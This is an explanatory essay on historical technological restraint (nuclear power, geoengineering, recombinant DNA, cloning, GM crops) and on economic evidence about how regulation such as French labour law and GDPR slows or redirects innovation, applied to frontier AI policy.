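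In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. The Breakthrough Institute, where two of them worked, summarises their conclusion as "no inherent cost escalation trend". Koomey and colleagues reply that only South Korea's costs clearly fell in the modern era, and that those figures came from the country's own utility without an independent audit. Liu and colleagues find that costs also fell in China, where they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. They attribute this to stable rules, state support and the replacement of imported parts with Chinese ones. Their figures come from public sources, and few independent audits exist to check them.

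### How limits on building slow improvement

Economists usually write a learning curve, like the one that made solar power competitive, as

$$C(x) = C_1 x^{-b}$$

where *x* is the number of units made so far, $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of *x* then cuts the cost by the same fraction, called the learning rate, which equals $1 - 2^{-b}$.

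Suppose the cost of a plant falls by 20% each time the number built doubles. By the 20th plant, the cost is 80% of what it was at the 10th, and by the 160th it is 41%. A country that stops at 20 plants therefore pays almost twice as much for its next one as a country that went on to 160, so its utilities have good reason to order something else. In this way, a rule that limits only construction can also hold back the technology.

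AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* makes this argument about nuclear power. It draws on Lang's *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (2017), which found that costs fell rapidly until the late 1960s and then began to rise in the countries he studied. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate a learning rate of −115% for the whole American industry, meaning each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15.

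Reactor costs might not have kept falling even if governments had allowed more building. Koomey and colleagues note that the early, falling costs belonged to much smaller reactors. They also point out that factories make solar panels by the million, while thousands of people assemble a reactor on site. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined four standard American designs separately and found that the first plant was the cheapest in three of them. There is some evidence, though, that repeating a design lowers costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found this in France, and Pielke reports that the second of two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost less than the first. American utilities stopped building before anyone could find out how large such savings would be.

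Development slowed in other countries as well. AI Impacts observes that the countries now building reactors still use types developed before 1970. Construction did eventually shift to China, but this took decades. China now has just under half of the reactors being built worldwide and aims for 110 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, more than the United States had in 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan*.

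### Scientists who hold each other back

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with fine particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion a year of climate damage by mid-century. Scientists proposed the idea in 1974, but publishing on it was nearly taboo for decades, with only one or two papers a year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo with an essay, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year.

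Researchers remained unable to run outdoor experiments on solar geoengineering. Most climate scientists opposed them, so funding was scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against the few that researchers proposed. Opponents argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing this would require experiments. The restraint has lasted about fifty years without a comprehensive ban, though it is weakening. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor tests, and a start-up called Stardust raised $60 million.

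Biologists have restrained themselves more formally. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. The pause was voluntary, but no violation became known. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they couldn't survive outside the lab.

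The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded in 1976, and began to relax them within a few years as the dangers seemed smaller. The pause delayed most of the field by only months. Researchers made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and it was on the market by 1983. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can redirect a new field towards safer methods. But these scientists asked for a short pause in a small field, before there was much money in it.

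Human cloning met strong opposition. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within days President Bill Clinton barred the use of federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off too. European countries drew up a treaty against it in 1998, and dozens of countries have banned it, though the United States has no federal ban. Most scientists also opposed it, partly because Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Almost thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists.

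People stopped human reproductive cloning but kept using the underlying technique on animals. Companies clone pets and prize cattle, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Demand for human cloning was also weak, because most people who want a child have other ways to have one. It is therefore a poor test of whether restraint can hold against a strong incentive.

### Regulators who take the blame and get no credit

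A human challenge trial tests a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. This is faster than an ordinary trial, which has to wait for enough people to catch the disease by chance. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, but they remain rare, mainly because research ethics boards are reluctant to approve them. American boards got much of their power from a law passed in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

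AI Impacts thinks that challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers didn't test a covid vaccine this way until regulators had already approved several. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the losses at 100,000 to a million lives and at least a trillion dollars. These figures are very rough, and AI Impacts' own essay gives a more cautious estimate of "many thousands of lives". This caution delayed the vaccines rather than stopping them. The work also didn't move abroad in any useful sense. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines earlier than Western countries, but by AI Impacts' account those vaccines worked less well because the best medical research was still in the West.

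The boards' caution makes sense given how people judge them. If a volunteer dies in a trial, the public will blame the board that approved it, whereas nobody blames a board for the people who died while a vaccine was late. Suppose *p* is the chance that a trial ends badly, *B* is the blame if it does and *K* is the credit if it goes well. A board that cares only about its reputation approves the trial when

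$$(1-p)K > pB$$

If *K* is zero, it should refuse every trial that carries any risk at all, however many lives the trial might save.

Nuclear regulators face a similar imbalance. People would blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a meltdown, but hardly anyone blames it for coal smoke. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03. AI Impacts estimates that if the United States moved a fifth of its electricity from coal to cheaper, less heavily regulated nuclear power, it would save about $16 billion a year in direct costs and prevent roughly 20,000 deaths.

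### Warning incidents

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded. The following year Italians voted by large majorities against nuclear power, and by 1990 the country had closed all four of its plants. A later government wanted to build new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the idea in 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Germany decided after Fukushima to close its remaining reactors, and shut down the last ones in April 2023. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing just half of Germany's reactors led to 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution and added $1.6 billion a year in running costs.

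People who already opposed a technology can use an accident to persuade others. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, find that construction of nuclear plants fell permanently after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies gave more money to politicians after the accident, and those donations became correlated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. This suggests that fear had more effect because a rival industry stood to gain from it. They also find that, because fewer new reactors were built, operators met demand by running old ones past their planned retirement, and that such reactors have more accidents.

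AI Impacts is unsure how much such incidents change people's minds and how much they just give opponents a memorable example. The dispute over Three Mile Island, for example, is hard to settle because reactor orders had almost stopped before the accident.

An incident can even damage an unrelated technology. In March 1996 the British government, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef. Genetically modified soya beans began to reach Europe later that year. Consumers had little faith left in official statements about food, campaigners called the new products "Frankenstein foods", and supermarkets took them off the shelves.

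From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops or foods, although no law had ordered a halt. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the EU in 2006, but the ruling changed little on European farms. Since 2015 each member state has been able to ban growing modified crops, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

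Restraint almost stopped the cultivation of genetically modified crops in most of Europe, and much of the industry moved to the Americas. The German company BASF, for example, moved the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012. The crops spread quickly outside Europe, and by 2019 farmers were planting about 190 million hectares a year. Europe imports modified soya in bulk to feed its animals. It may be becoming less restrictive about newer methods, since EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants.

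### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, gives a much longer list in *Paths Untaken* (2022). It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Investors in England neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

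Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. Weapons that countries built despite treaties are much better known than weapons that were planned but never built, some of which have no surviving public record. When people do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked. This all makes the inevitability thesis seem more plausible.

The opposite mistake is to credit caution when a technology failed because it was expensive or not very useful, and some entries on Maas's list look doubtful for this reason. Electric cars were about as popular as petrol cars in the United States in the early 1900s. Maas attributes their decline to local tastes, including a belief that petrol engines were more masculine. A simpler explanation is that batteries were heavy and ran down quickly. Nuclear-powered aircraft also had serious practical problems, as Maas acknowledges.

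One way to tell whether restraint or something else held a technology back is to look at places without the restraint. Petrol cars won almost everywhere, whatever local people thought of electric ones, and electric vehicles survived mainly in jobs where range didn't matter, such as delivering milk in Britain, which suggests that batteries were the problem. Genetically modified crops did very well outside Europe, and China has built dozens of nuclear reactors, so restraint must explain much of what happened to those technologies in Europe and the United States. The test doesn't work for technologies that everyone avoided, such as human cloning. It can also mislead when restraint in one country keeps costs high everywhere, as it may have done with nuclear power.

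AI Impacts has a different reason to doubt that its own three cases, nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials, show people resisting a strong temptation, and considers it the biggest one. All three offered enormous benefits to society, but it isn't clear that any company or government could have kept much of the gain. For example, cleaner air benefits everyone, including people who buy no electricity from a nuclear plant, and Pfizer would have sold about as many covid vaccines if it had started a month or two later.

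Genetically modified crops are better evidence on this point. Seed companies could patent their products and charge farmers every year, and they lobbied hard to enter the European market, but they still failed to make the crops common there. However, European consumers gave up very little, because ordinary food remained cheap and modified soya was still imported as animal feed.

### How AI compares

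The table compares these technologies with frontier AI. The entries are rough judgements, and those for recombinant DNA describe how things looked in 1974.

| Technology | Substitutes | Profit a developer could keep | Military value | Visibility of the work | Could one violation do the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Coal, gas, later renewables | Moderate | Some, through its link to weapons | Very high | Locally; total risk grows with the number of plants |
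| Solar geoengineering | Cutting emissions, at greater cost | Low | Low | High at full scale | Yes, if one country kept it up |
| Challenge trials | Slower trials | Low | Very low | High | No, beyond the volunteers |
| Recombinant DNA | Few | Unknown | Some | Low | Scientists feared so |
| Modified crops | Ordinary crops | High | Very low | High | Unlikely |
| Human cloning | Other fertility treatment | Low | Very low | Low until a birth | Only to those involved |
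| Frontier AI | None for AI as a whole | Very high | Very high | Mixed | Possibly |

Profit and military value are the strongest reasons to expect that AI will be harder to restrain than the other technologies in the table, none of which offered both on a similar scale. Nuclear weapons had immense military value, and although most countries that considered them gave them up, the most powerful countries built them. Maas adds that restraint has been easier when a project would take a long time and produce nothing to sell before it was finished. AI companies sell each model while they work on the next.

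A technology is also easier to stop when something else can replace it. Germany could close its reactors because it had coal, gas and wind, and coal companies in other countries willingly helped turn opinion against nuclear power. No comparable industry would replace everything that AI does, though an AI system that asks for approval could often replace one that acts without supervision.

It is probably too late for stigma among scientists to keep AI research small. The taboo on geoengineering held back a field that produced a paper or two a year, whereas a great many researchers have already built careers on AI. Particular practices could still become stigmatised, as human cloning did, and AI Impacts hopes that building AI in defiance of regulations will come to seem as villainous as building an unauthorised nuclear reactor. AI has also had its own warning incidents, though AI companies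 now have more money for lobbying than most of their opponents.

AI's physical requirements make restraint easier. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and only one or two companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. A government can therefore regulate a handful of companies instead of thousands of laboratories. Inspectors would still need access to the computers, because a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one updating a search engine. They would also have to act before a developer published the model's weights.

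Rules that only limit deployment may slow AI less than they slowed nuclear reactors, because AI developers can keep improving models without releasing them, while utilities had to build reactors to learn how to build them more cheaply. Limits on sales would still slow AI developers somewhat, since they need customers' money to buy chips. AI Impacts is very uncertain how large the effect would be.

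The number of developers matters most if a single violation could do the harm. A rule that prevents nine nuclear plants out of ten removes most of the risk, but a rule that nine AI developers out of ten obey may achieve very little if one uncontrolled system could cause a global disaster. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 86% for three developers but only 60% for ten. Restraint of AI would therefore have to be much stricter than restraint of nuclear power to be equally effective, and it would become harder to maintain as chips became affordable to more organisations.

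Most of the long pauses that AI Impacts has found lasted about 50 years. It reports that Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the essay defending the inevitability thesis, thought gradually tightening ordinary regulation might hold AI research back for that long. He expected an indefinite pause to require something like a worldwide police state. AI Impacts replies that American nuclear construction nearly stopped for 45 years while the country remained free and the rest of the economy grew. That is a fair answer to the worry about a police state, but Americans could get electricity from other fuels throughout those years, and no foreign rival gained a decisive advantage by building more reactors.

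## How much regulation slows or redirects innovation: the measured effects

Few rules burden an industry as heavily as safety rules burdened American nuclear power. Most add some paperwork, staff and legal risk, and companies carry on. Economists have tried to measure how much less those companies then invent, and whether they invent different things, which requires estimating what they would have invented without the rule. The better studies compare similar companies, only some of which are subject to the rule. Comparing a heavily regulated country with a lightly regulated one doesn't help much, because the two also differ in their schools, taxes and investors.

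### The fiftieth employee

When a French company hires its 50th worker, labour law requires it to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Many owners avoid these rules by staying small, so France has an unusually large number of companies just under the limit. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen asked whether the rules also discourage owners from innovating, since a successful invention tends to make a company grow.

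The researchers matched tax records with patents for 182,347 companies between 1994 and 2007, all with between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data. The share of companies that patented anything rises almost in a straight line with size, dips just before 50 employees, then rises again less steeply. The dip suggests an effect of regulation, but it could have another cause. An owner who has stayed at 48 employees for years may simply have little ambition.

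In a second test, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used changes in demand that owners couldn't control. They recorded which products about 20,600 French exporting manufacturers sold to which countries at the start. If one of those countries later bought more of a company's product from the rest of the world, that company had a larger market. A company that sold cars to China in 2000, for example, gained from the boom in Chinese car-buying. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents around two years later, but companies with 45 to 49 employees responded far less. An owner's lack of ambition can't easily explain the weaker response, because the result held when the three economists allowed each company its own long-run trend.

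### How a dip becomes 5.7%

To get a figure for the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues built a model in which the rules act like a tax on the profits of every company above the threshold. A company in the model keeps adding research until a further euro of it would bring in less than a euro of expected profit. The tax lowers the expected profit, so the company stops sooner. How much sooner depends on how quickly research costs rise as a company tries to invent more, which the model measures with a number *η*. If *τ* is the tax rate, a large company does this fraction of the research it would do untaxed:

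$$(1-\tau)^{\frac{1}{\eta-1}}$$

In the French data, patents rise with company size about 5% less steeply above the threshold than below it, so the fraction is 0.949. Earlier research on companies of similar size suggests *η* is 1.5, which makes the exponent 2. Solving $(1-\tau)^2 = 0.949$ gives a tax of about 2.6%. The total loss of innovation is 5.7%, slightly more than 5%, because companies just below the threshold also hold back and fewer new companies start. This would lower France's yearly growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

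The 5.7% loss is a very uncertain estimate. It rises to 9.2% if *η* is 1.3 and falls to 2.9% if *η* is 2. The difference between the two slopes is also smaller than its standard error. When Aghion and colleagues drew 100,000 plausible pairs of slopes, the middle half of the resulting losses ranged from about 1% to about 10.5%. Among exporting manufacturers, which patent a lot, two separate methods gave a loss of 14–15%. So there is good evidence that the rules deter some inventions, but only a rough idea of how many.

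The rules deterred small improvements more than breakthroughs. Aghion and colleagues found that the dip at 50 employees almost disappears for the tenth of patents that later inventors cited most. For these patents, companies just below the threshold also responded to a larger market about as much as others did. The results were the same when they instead measured how far a patent's text departs from earlier patents in its field. A small improvement probably isn't worth the added regulation that comes with a 50th worker, but a breakthrough that lets a company hire dozens more is. Allowing for this difference reduces the estimated loss only slightly, to 5.3%, because small improvements are valuable too.

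The rules also changed what companies invented. Companies near the threshold that gained a larger market became less likely to patent most things but more likely to patent automation, which lets a company sell more without hiring anyone. Rules meant to protect workers thus encouraged inventions that replace them, which is a warning for anyone who hopes that regulation will steer AI towards assisting workers.

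Other labour laws have had different effects from the French rules. Aghion and colleagues cite research which found that innovation rose in American states that restricted unfair dismissal, perhaps because employees put more into a new idea when their employer can't sack them and keep the proceeds. Another study they cite compared countries and found that job protection discouraged radical inventions but didn't affect incremental ones, the reverse of the French result. The 5.7% figure also covers only the costs of the French rules and leaves out the security and the say in how the company is run that employees may gain.

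### A third of the apps

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more relevant to AI than French labour law, because it governs the use of personal data, which many AI systems learn from. Since 25 May 2018, companies have needed a legal basis, such as consent, to use this data. They must also state the purpose in advance and keep records to prove they comply. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

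Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared from the store each quarter before the GDPR took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. About a third of all apps vanished within a few quarters, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of all usage, so they were not worth much to users. The apps that were never launched were probably worth more. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%, so the law seems to have prevented successful apps almost as often as unsuccessful ones. Its costs would have deterred only the unsuccessful ones if developers had been able to predict which apps would succeed.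 Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps. The loss is 17.5% if developers can predict success a little, as the smaller fall in successful apps suggests, and about 13% if apps are much better substitutes for one another than the study assumes.

All these estimates depend on GDPR having caused the fall, and the study has no control group because Janßen and colleagues couldn't find developers whom the law hadn't affected. In the year after GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps made in the EU disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of apps made in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. They conclude that GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a simpler reading is that something else was removing apps.

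Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, think that Google, rather than GDPR, was responsible for the loss of apps from its store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then began its first large purge of outdated ones. The decline started at the end of March 2018, almost two months before GDPR applied, when more than 116,000 apps vanished in a single day. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, and it had been shrinking at a similar rate before. Europe also brought in less than 18% of the revenue from Google's store, so it would be odd for a European law to drive out a third of its apps worldwide.

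Google's purge explains the disappearances better than the fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that new arrivals also fell by about half in Apple's store, which the purge can't have caused. Some developers also blamed the law directly. In a survey of 650 developers in Germany, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. That share is much smaller than the fall in new apps, though the survey missed developers who had given up altogether. GDPR probably prevented many apps, but the headline figures are too high to rely on.

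The law may also have changed the apps that did appear. Before it, about half of new apps asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to the user's location or contacts. Afterwards, about 44% did, though part of that drop continued an earlier trend.

### Investors, cloud computing and new products

Most other studies of GDPR do have a comparison group. They use a method called difference in differences, which takes the change in Europe and subtracts the change somewhere else over the same period:

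$$\text{effect} = (\text{EU}_{\text{after}} - \text{EU}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{US}_{\text{after}} - \text{US}_{\text{before}})$$

If a worldwide boom raises the figures for both Europe and America, its effect cancels out. The method fails if something other than the law makes the two diverge at the same time.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) found that European start-ups did worse at raising money after GDPR than American ones, with roughly a quarter fewer deals a month. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, so that a general drift of money towards America, which would affect both, cancels out. It still finds a 19.2% relative decline in European funding rounds that had American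 investors and no European ones. An earlier version (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors partly made up for this by joining rounds that Europeans led.

These figures can exaggerate Europe's loss. Suppose an American fund backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin. The gap between America and Europe widens by two deals, although Europe has lost only one and the worldwide total hasn't changed. GDPR also can't explain much of Europe's shortage of venture capital, which averaged 0.2% of GDP over a decade, against 0.7% in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. Even if GDPR had cut all European venture investment by a fifth, reversing the cut would only raise 0.2% to 0.25%.

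Companies also stored and processed less data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European customers with similar American ones. The European customers stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing, as if the law had made data 20% more expensive. Their total production costs rose by only 0.1–0.5%, because data is a small part of what most companies spend.

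Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, don't accept the 20% figure. They point out that the largest falls were among manufacturers, which have less reason than software companies to worry about personal data. AI also uses a lot of cloud computing, and American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated. European cloud use grew fast throughout, so the 20% figure reflects slower growth rather than a decline.

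The measured effects on new products are small. *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) used a long-running survey of German companies and found that GDPR didn't reduce their innovation overall. According to Martin and von Grafenstein's account, sales of products that were new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales of products that were new only to the company rose by 1.8%. Blind and colleagues think the law made companies reorganise their data, which revealed ways to improve existing products but left less time for inventing new ones.

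GDPR had the opposite effect to France's labour rules, which deterred small improvements and spared breakthroughs. Both results make sense, because the French rules penalise a company for growing slightly, while GDPR takes up the time of the engineers and lawyers whom an unfamiliar product needs most. No general rule about regulation and radical innovation would have predicted both results, so applying either to AI is risky.

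Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed all this research expecting to find modest effects, and planned to call their paper "Much Ado about Little". They concluded instead that GDPR significantly harms innovation. But they also say that most measured effects are small, and their conclusion relies a good deal on surveys. In 2019, 14% of the companies that answered a German trade association's survey said that GDPR had stopped an innovation project. In later years the figure was never below 56% and once reached 100%, which probably reflects irritation with the law as well as lost projects. Still, nearly all the econometric studies stop by 2021, and a small effect could become large if it builds up each year.

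Some effects fade. Before the law applied, European news websites gave each visitor about 87 tracking cookies from other companies. The number fell to about 32 just afterward, then rose to about 58 as websites got better at obtaining consent. A study that ended in the summer of 2018 would have greatly overstated how much the law reduced tracking.

### Why a rule changes what people invent

Economists use the term "directed technical change" when prices, taxes and rules steer research. The idea goes back at least to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when something becomes more expensive, people try to invent ways of using less of it. Daron Acemoglu and others later built formal models of the idea.

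Suppose a company can pursue one of two lines of research. Line A would bring in €100 million and cost €60 million, leaving a profit of €40 million. Line B would bring in €80 million and cost €50 million, leaving €30 million. The company chooses A. If the government then puts a €15 million tax on A's product, the profit from A falls to €25 million and the company switches to B, although nobody has banned A or subsidised B. With a €9 million tax, A would still make €31 million, and the company would stay with it.

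Research on B then makes further research on B cheaper, because the company has trained people, built tools and learned what doesn't work. Suppose each year of experience cuts the cost by €3 million. If the government repeals the tax after three years, B yields €39 million and A yields €40 million, so the company goes back to A. If the tax lasts four years, B yields €42 million and the company stays with it for good. A temporary rule can therefore have a permanent effect if it lasts long enough.

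The same process means that the longer the government waits, the larger the tax has to be. At the start, any tax over €10 million would have made the company switch. If the government does nothing for five years while the company gets better at A, the profit from A rises to €55 million, and the tax would have to exceed €25 million. Hooker's history of AI hardware shows the same pattern, in which each improvement to chips and software for mainstream neural networks made the alternatives relatively less attractive.

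### Car engines

Aghion and Van Reenen, two of the economists behind the French study, had earlier tested this theory on the car industry with three colleagues. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016) divides car patents into "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and "dirty" ones, for combustion engines. Fuel prices differ between countries, largely because of taxes, and car makers sell in different mixes of countries. When fuel was 10% more expensive in a company's markets, the company produced roughly 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones.

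Companies that had patented many combustion engines also tended to keep patenting them, as did those located among other inventors of such engines. David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) found a similar response to prices in American energy patents from 1970 to 1994, with more than half of the effect arriving within five years. This is fast for an energy system but slow compared with recent progress in AI.

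However, patenting a technology is different from producing a practical car. Electric cars became practical partly because laptop and phone makers had spent years improving lithium batteries for their own products. Fuel taxes gave car makers a reason to work on electric vehicles, but they don't alone explain why the vehicles eventually sold.

### Replacing CFCs

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, looked for substitutes for the other uses but largely gave up around 1980, when more regulation began to seem unlikely. The possible substitutes cost more to make, and nobody would pay extra for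 them.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely. DuPont resumed work on substitutes, and within a few years several companies were selling a new refrigerant, HFC-134a. Chemists had known how to make the compound for decades, but there was no market for it until the treaty restricted CFCs.

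Eugenie Dugoua, in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared patents and scientific articles about CFC substitutes with those about other industrial chemicals that the Montreal Protocol didn't cover. After countries signed the treaty in 1987, work on the substitutes grew much faster, so a general rise in chemical research can't fully explain the growth.

The CFC treaty is the most encouraging case for people who want to redirect AI. A few large companies made most of the product, as with frontier models, and the treaty directly restricted the harmful chemicals. Those companies also knew that their rivals would face the same limits and that they could make money from the replacement. But the replacement worked nearly as well in a refrigerator, while nobody yet has an equally capable AI system that is known to be safe. The new refrigerants also turned out to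 be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those too. The treaty had penalised ozone damage but not warming, so companies had no reason to avoid chemicals that warmed the climate. A rule that penalises one kind of harm from AI could likewise push developers towards designs with a different fault.

### Can a rule pay for itself?

In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, suggested that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations they should have made anyway. The weak version of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that rules stimulate some kinds of innovation. The strong version is that these innovations more than cover the companies' compliance costs.

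The evidence supports the weak version fairly well. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer (1997) found that American industries whose environmental costs rose later spent more on research, although they didn't clearly produce more patents. The strong version has much less support. Paul Lanoie and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 4,200 factories in seven rich countries and found that stricter rules led to more environmental research. That research helped the factories' finances, but not by enough to cover the cost of the rules. Some other studies have found net gains in particular industries.

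One objection to the strong version is that a company shouldn't need a law to force it into a change that would make it richer. Porter answered that managers overlook opportunities and put off disruptive work. GDPR may be an example. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of large American financial companies, which found that those with more business in Europe later invested more in AI and got more out of it. The law had forced them to put their data in order, and AI needs orderly data. But the study covered only 11 companies, all rich and American.

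German companies' experience fits the strong version less well. Even those that complained about GDPR sold more of their improved products. But Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of these improvements were changes companies had to make to comply, which the survey counted as innovation although customers wouldn't pay extra for them. GDPR also created a compliance software industry, but American companies came to dominate it.

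### What GDPR did to AI research

GDPR also allows a direct test of whether regulation redirects AI research. A law that makes personal data harder to use should shift research away from methods that need a lot of data, as deep learning usually does, and toward methods that need less, such as systems that follow written rules or train on artificial data. Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 into these two groups.

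The law did shift innovation towards data-saving AI, mostly among companies based in the EU, according to VoxEU's summary of the results, *Redirecting AI* (2025). Martin and von Grafenstein report 1.6% more data-saving patents, 1.5% fewer data-intensive ones, and 1.1% fewer AI patents overall from EU companies. The shift went in the direction the theory predicted, but it was tiny beside the worldwide move towards deep learning in the same decade. Data-intensive AI was so much more profitable that the law acted like the €9 million tax in the example above. American companies also kept their wide lead in data-saving patents, so Europe didn't come to dominate the kind of AI that its law favoured.

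### What a 5.7% slowdown would mean for AI

Percentages like these are easier to judge as dates. Suppose developers would reach some AI capability in 24 months, and a rule cuts their rate of progress by a fraction *r*. The step then takes

$$\frac{24}{1-r}$$

months. With the French figure of 5.7%, this is 24 divided by 0.943, or about 25.5 months, so the delay is a month and a half.

| Cut in the rate of progress | Source of the figure | Time to finish the step | Delay |
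|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | Low French estimate; also close to the fall in EU companies' AI patents | 24.2 months | About a week |
| 5.7% | Main French estimate | 25.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 15.2% | French manufacturers that export | 28.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 33.3% | Invented | 36 months | 12 months |

To delay a two-year step by a year, a rule would have to cut the rate of progress by a third, far more than any of these studies found. But six weeks is much shorter than the American lead that ChinaTalk estimated, so an American rule that caused a six-week delay would hold back the world's frontier by the full six weeks.

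This is only an illustration. The 5.7% is a long-run, economy-wide loss of innovation, and nobody has shown that a single line of research slows by the same proportion. The estimate comes from French labour rules that apply to companies with 50 or more workers, a size frontier developers passed long ago. Those rules also did not reduce breakthrough innovation, so if the next AI capability depends on a breakthrough, the right figure might be zero.

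The calculation also assumes that developers progress at a steady rate. If research speed would otherwise double every year because companies keep installing more chips, and the rule cuts that speed by 5.7% throughout, the step takes about 24.8 months. The delay is then only about three weeks, because the extra chips still arrive on schedule and make up for part of the loss. But if research speeds up because each model helps to build the next, a slower start also postpones that help, and the delay returns to a month and a half.

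### What carries over to frontier AI

Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, and this probably applies to AI as well. GDPR cost smaller companies about $1.7 million each and large ones up to $70 million, according to an estimate in Computing's *Regulation has made EU firms less data-hungry*. A start-up that had raised $5 million would have to spend about a third of it on compliance, while a frontier developer could pay $70 million without changing its plans much. In an earlier version of the German study, Rammer, Blind and Niebel (2022) found that older and larger companies gained more from improved products after GDPR than younger and smaller ones did. According to VoxEU, the law also strengthened established companies in AI.

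This supports Ng's fear that burdens on development would entrench the biggest companies. It also suggests that paperwork is a poor way to slow frontier AI, because it would mostly stop companies that weren't at the frontier. Paperwork might slow the leaders indirectly, since a company with fewer challengers has less reason to hurry, but these studies don't measure that effect.

Patents may also be a poor measure of innovation in AI. They work reasonably well for French manufacturers, but AI companies keep many of their most valuable methods secret, and a new model can be far more capable than the last one without any important patent. A law could therefore delay a frontier model by six months without changing the patent data.

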